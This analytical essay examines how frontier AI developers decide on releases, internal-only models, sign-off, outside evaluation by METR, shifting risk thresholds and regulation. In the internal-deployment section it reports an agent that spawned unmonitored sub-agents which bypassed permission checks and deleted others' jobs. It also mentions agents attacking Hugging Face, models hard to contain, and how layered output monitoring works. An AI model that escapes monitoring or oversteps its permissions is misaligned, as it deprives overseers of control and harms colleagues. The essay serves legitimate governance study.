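If only one company is careful, the overall result is slightly worse than if neither is, because the benefit lost is larger than the harm prevented. If both are careful, the result is by far the best. A company in this position should want a reliable agreement, and should promise to be careful if its competitor is. Anthropic's second commitment has roughly this form. It is sensible, but it achieves nothing until each company can verify what the other is doing.

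A small error in the estimate that 9 of the 12 units of harm would happen anyway could also overturn the case for open release. If the true figure is below 8.5, staged access is better even when the developer counts only added harm. Nobody can measure such a figure to within half a unit, and the company making the estimate usually wants to release its model.

A company can also help create the harm that it treats as inevitable. Anthropic's August risk report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, describes several ways the company speeds up other developers. These developers train models on Claude's answers without permission, use Claude in their own research, and pick up Anthropic's ideas, while Anthropic's success attracts investment to the whole industry. If a competitor's agent exists partly because of Anthropic's earlier releases, Anthropic cannot fairly treat all the harm from that agent as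 independent of its own decisions.

Anthropic's policy limits marginal arguments, which hold that the company adds little to the risk from other systems. It defines the baseline as risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, which should exclude harm that Anthropic could help prevent. The company must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its reports, even if it adds little to that risk. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board must also approve any marginal argument that plays a major role.

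### Anthropic's verdict on itself

In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. Most of the benefits it listed came from Anthropic being among the leading developers. They included its cautious handling of Claude Mythos Preview, support for safety laws, alignment research, and refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses. In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic had grouped the benefits under especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical for others, and informing the world about AI.

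These benefits are real, but they make the comparison with the risks hard to test. Alignment research might justify running an AI company but not releasing a particular model, since the company could publish the research and delay the model. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the claims but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own work should continue.

Anthropic's risk ratings have also risen. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. By the time it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain.

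A limit set at "very low" would have stopped that release, which the comparison allowed. This shows how a comparison can let the accepted risk rise one step at a time, as the critics fear, though the release may have been justified because a low risk can be worth taking. Anthropic could make such a rise easier to notice by stating in advance the risk rating at which no benefit could justify a release.

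### What safeguards cost, and who pays

Developers can often keep much of a model's benefit while removing more of its risk, for example by staging access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws, and delayed wider access. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

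Everyone outside the group bears the drawbacks. A small hospital's engineers may need help with security more than a large bank's do, but they are less likely to be on the list. OpenAI's staged release of Astra also affected users with no interest in hacking. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI warned that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users could review a paused action and continue, but the task would stop for customers who had built Astra into their own software.

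Monitoring takes up computing power that the developer could use for other work. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of computers would get about a sixth less work from its models if it monitored everything (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). OpenAI checks every piece of text a model produces with detectors that need little computing, and sends only suspicious cases to AI investigators that need more. Checking everything with the investigators would presumably take far more computing.

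A fifth more computing is a modest requirement for catching an agent that has broken out of its test environment. But competitors can skip this safeguard and avoid the extra computing, so the collective-action problem could lead developers to drop it.

A third approach is to make the model less capable of harm. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

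Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model matters most when anyone can download the model, as has been possible with Kimi K3.1 Pro since November. A developer can't monitor a model on other people's computers or ban a user who misuses it, but the model will still lack that knowledge unless somebody trains it again. The drawback is that defenders lose the same skills as attackers. Staged access avoids this, so it is the better choice for a developer that keeps its model on its own servers.

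### Do the defensive benefits arrive?

The case for releasing a hacking model to defenders depends on the flaws it finds being repaired, which requires somebody to write a fix and users to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

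That figure probably understates the eventual benefit, since repairs take time and the list may not include the latest ones. Large companies can also make repairs much faster. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Models help defenders when a company has enough engineers to fix the flaws the models find. But much widely used software depends on a few volunteers, who may only get a longer list of problems.

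Unrepaired flaws also limit the benefit of staged access, which is meant to give defenders a head start. Defenders gain little if most of the flaws are still there when attackers get a similar model. If 5 of the 7 units of benefit from staged access in the example come from repaired software, and defenders fix only one flaw in 20 in time, the benefit shrinks to 2.25 units, barely more than the 2 units of harm.

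A published fix can help attackers at first because it shows them where the flaw was. Astra worked from such fixes when it scored 100% on ExploitBench, and an attacker with a similar model could use them against anyone who had not yet installed the update. Developers that claim a defensive benefit should therefore count the flaws that users have patched. They could increase that number by paying for flaws to be fixed as well as found.

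### Keeping the strongest models inside

If a model seems too dangerous to release, its developer can use it only inside the company. Anthropic did this with a model it calls Model 2, and Axios reported in August that the company had no plans to release it. According to Mowshowitz's account of the risk report, Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might not be releasing Model 2 because it is specialised for internal work, or because the company worries about misuse or about helping competitors catch up.

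By November this had become a wider dispute. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

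Restricting a model to internal use prevents some harm, because criminals cannot trick it into helping them and competitors cannot train their own models on its answers. But this restriction does little to prevent theft. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security in August was not designed to stop states from stealing its models, and thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

A model inside an AI company may also have access that no customer would give it. In one case described in the August report, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Staff noticed only because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic said its monitoring still did not cover all employees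 or everything that ran on such computers.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running inside a company, with fewer safeguards than a public product would have had. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. Keeping a model internal therefore makes people safer only if its safeguards are strong enough for the extra access it has there.

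Keeping a model internal also changes who benefits. The developer still gets faster research, which may bring even more dangerous models sooner, while customers get nothing and outside defenders cannot use the model to repair their software. The public may also know less about which models exist, although Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Releasing the model only to defenders would spread the benefits more widely, and stopping training would prevent more of the harm. Internal use is easier for a company to choose than either option because it keeps the research advantage and avoids the risk of public misuse, but other people still bear much of the remaining danger.

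## Who makes the decision, and can outsiders check it?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say over whether to accept a model's remaining risk, but also has to bring in revenue and keep up with competitors. Colleagues can object, and a few people can overrule the decision. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, though usually only after release and on terms the company has agreed to.

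### Sign-off at OpenAI

Before a release, OpenAI's staff write two documents for the Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or conclude that they are too weak and propose stricter conditions.

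The framework gives the group no power to "filibuster", so it cannot block a release by withholding its advice. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who kept recommending delays could therefore lose the post within a year.

Once the chief executive or a delegate has accepted the risk, only the board can stop the release. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. But the framework does not require directors to approve a release in advance, so to stop one they have to learn of a problem and act quickly. Reversing a release also achieves less than preventing one, because attackers may already have used the model.

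### Sign-off at Anthropic

Anthropic's internal experts draft each risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer is Sam McCandlish, who is also one of the company's founders, according to Brinsa. Both people who sign therefore have a strong interest in Anthropic's success.

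The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after these two have approved it. The trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its members own no stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report too. No other step requires the agreement of people with no financial interest.

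However, someone must first decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in the case. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets unclear wording, so the officer could in effect decide whether their own decision needs further approval.

| Who | What they do | Do they gain from a release? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Probably, as employees | No |
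| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's board | Oversees | Indirectly, through the company's value | Yes, by reversing the decision |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's board | Receives the report, and approves it in marginal-risk cases | Some directors do | Yes in marginal-risk cases, otherwise only through its general authority |
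| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same | No | In marginal-risk cases |

Anthropic also relies on its employees to notice bad decisions. At least 200 of them see each risk report without redactions, and the rest of the regular staff see a version with very few redactions. Until July 2026 all regular staff were entitled to the full version, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. At OpenAI, employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

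### When must a company let outsiders in?

OpenAI decides case by case whether a model needs outside testing, and in its framework it promises such testing only when it is "available and feasible". Anthropic has a firmer rule, but it applies only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated research, and the public version of that report leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves.

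Anthropic has to hire an outside reviewer only after it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The rule therefore doesn't require a review if Anthropic mistakenly concludes that a model is below the threshold, which is when an outside check would be most useful. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to order a review at any time, which partly closes this gap. Anthropic has also voluntarily invited METR to review reports on models that the company believed were below the threshold.

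### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR found several faults:

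- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with people whose answers implied less risk.
- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.
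- The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards low answers.
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and people judge AI's effect on their own work badly. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

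The choice of answers offered to employees matters most. Even if all 16 had honestly chosen the lowest option, their answers would have been consistent with a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, so no company could have used them to call the risk "very low". The selective follow-up matters less because METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, although METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

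METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished evidence that supported this conclusion. The verdict was therefore probably right, but a survey like this could be just as reassuring about a later model that was dangerous.

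Anthropic's response was limited. METR expected the company to correct the miscounted answer and state that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements, so it wrote an updated review without those two criticisms. METR published both versions and advised readers to use the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Editing the report could not fix the survey's other faults. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and an option such as "<1% chance". It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as how fast its training methods were becoming more efficient.

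The review came too late to affect the release. METR began on March 6 and delivered its final versions on April 27, after the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months. By then Anthropic also had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

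### More access, but less public evidence

METR had much deeper access for its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its methods and conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

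Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Evidence about what speeds up AI research could help others speed it up, so publishing it could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

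Redaction had been a much smaller problem in METR's spring study of rogue agents at four companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not removed information important to its conclusions. Outsiders may therefore find it easier to check whether agents misbehave than whether AI is speeding up research, because evidence about research speed is worth more to competitors.

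A second evaluator could check the hidden evidence and publish only whether it agreed, or a government could demand the full report. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would keep the details from competitors while making the conclusion depend on more than one organisation's judgement.

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

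Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no stake in the company and do not depend on it for money or operations, but METR would still lose this source of evidence if the invitation ended. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

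### Do thresholds hold when models approach them?

Critics of safety frameworks suspect that companies move their thresholds when models get close to them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test case, because the company logs its changes and usually explains them.

| Date | How Anthropic defined the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
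| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | Acceleration means fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | It is AI's overall capabilities that must improve twice as fast, not researchers who must become twice as productive |
| July 2026 | The threshold is not crossed if AI's help only keeps the overall pace constant |

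The timing gives the critics some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, which was the ability to replace one junior employee, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy. The current threshold is much higher, requiring full replacement of the research staff or a doubling of the pace of progress.

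The April and July changes also ruled out the interpretations of the threshold that would have been easier to meet. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold speed-up. However unreliable that estimate was, it would have made it very hard to argue that the company was still below the threshold if the threshold had been a doubling of researchers' productivity.

There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that the early wording was poor. The danger comes from faster progress, not from more productive researchers. Anthropic made the April change after readers pointed out that its text could mean either, and months before its estimate came close to the threshold. Keeping a badly worded threshold for consistency could cause false alarms or leave the real danger undetected.

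Both explanations can be true of the same change. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It argued that a few employees added little to the risk of weapons misuse compared with a trick that let many users get past the filters. That argument is reasonable, but the change took effect on May 14, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

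OpenAI has a different problem. In April 2025, its framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. It was still promising a revision in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The security rules it then imposed on Astra may count as the missing safeguards, but OpenAI wrote them under pressure to release a valuable model.

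OpenAI and Anthropic also define their thresholds so differently that the same progress could cross one and not the other. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to speed up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. A company that was improving its models three times as fast as before would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold mark.

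After changing a definition, companies could judge each new model against both the old and new wording for a year. If the verdicts differed, readers would know that the change in definition was responsible, which would help them tell honest corrections from convenient ones. Anthropic's policy also suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards. Less would then depend on the exact wording of a single threshold.

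### What the law adds

Three sets of rules cover the largest developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
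|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must define | Its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it assesses and reduces that risk | Much the same | Its risk tiers, and its criteria for accepting a risk |
| What it must disclose | A public framework, a public report on each new model, and summaries for the state of the risks from internal use | A public framework and reports on new models | A framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office |
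| When it must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces the rules | The state's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
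| Can a regulator overrule a release? | No | No | Yes, once the model is on the European market |

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. New York and California now mainly require companies to publish their rules and tell the truth about them. California can also punish companies that break their own rules, which makes a voluntary framework partly binding.

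The European Commission has the strongest power. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it refuses. But no European official has to approve a model before its release, and the Commission's power is of little use when a company runs a model only inside its American offices. California's summaries of internal risk therefore matter, even though they inform the state without letting it intervene.

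OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is an example of compliance in practice. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must record why and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with an explanation. For European purposes, the directors of its Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks.

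The law has widened the range of dangers that OpenAI formally considers. The company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but European rules brought it back as "harmful manipulation". The new document also has tiers for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. Regulators can require a company to cover a subject, but so far the company largely decides its own thresholds and how much risk is acceptable.

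Some of the duties also leave room for judgement. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. That is sensible when the new model will soon replace the old one, but if a company releases models often, reports on models still in wide use could go out of date. Consulting outside experts is also optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" do so.

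### Can employees speak freely to evaluators?

Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain the data and point out what is missing from it. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do this. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

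The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

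The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. But the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a strong reason to say less, and evaluators cannot easily notice what those employees leave out.

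Existing protections are a poor fit for employees who talk to independent evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report breaches of their safety policies internally. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the gravest risks if they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not cover warnings to independent evaluators, and much of what evaluators need to hear, such as doubts about a survey's wording, is not a warning of danger. Companies could fix much of this in their access agreements by stating what employees may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for doing so.
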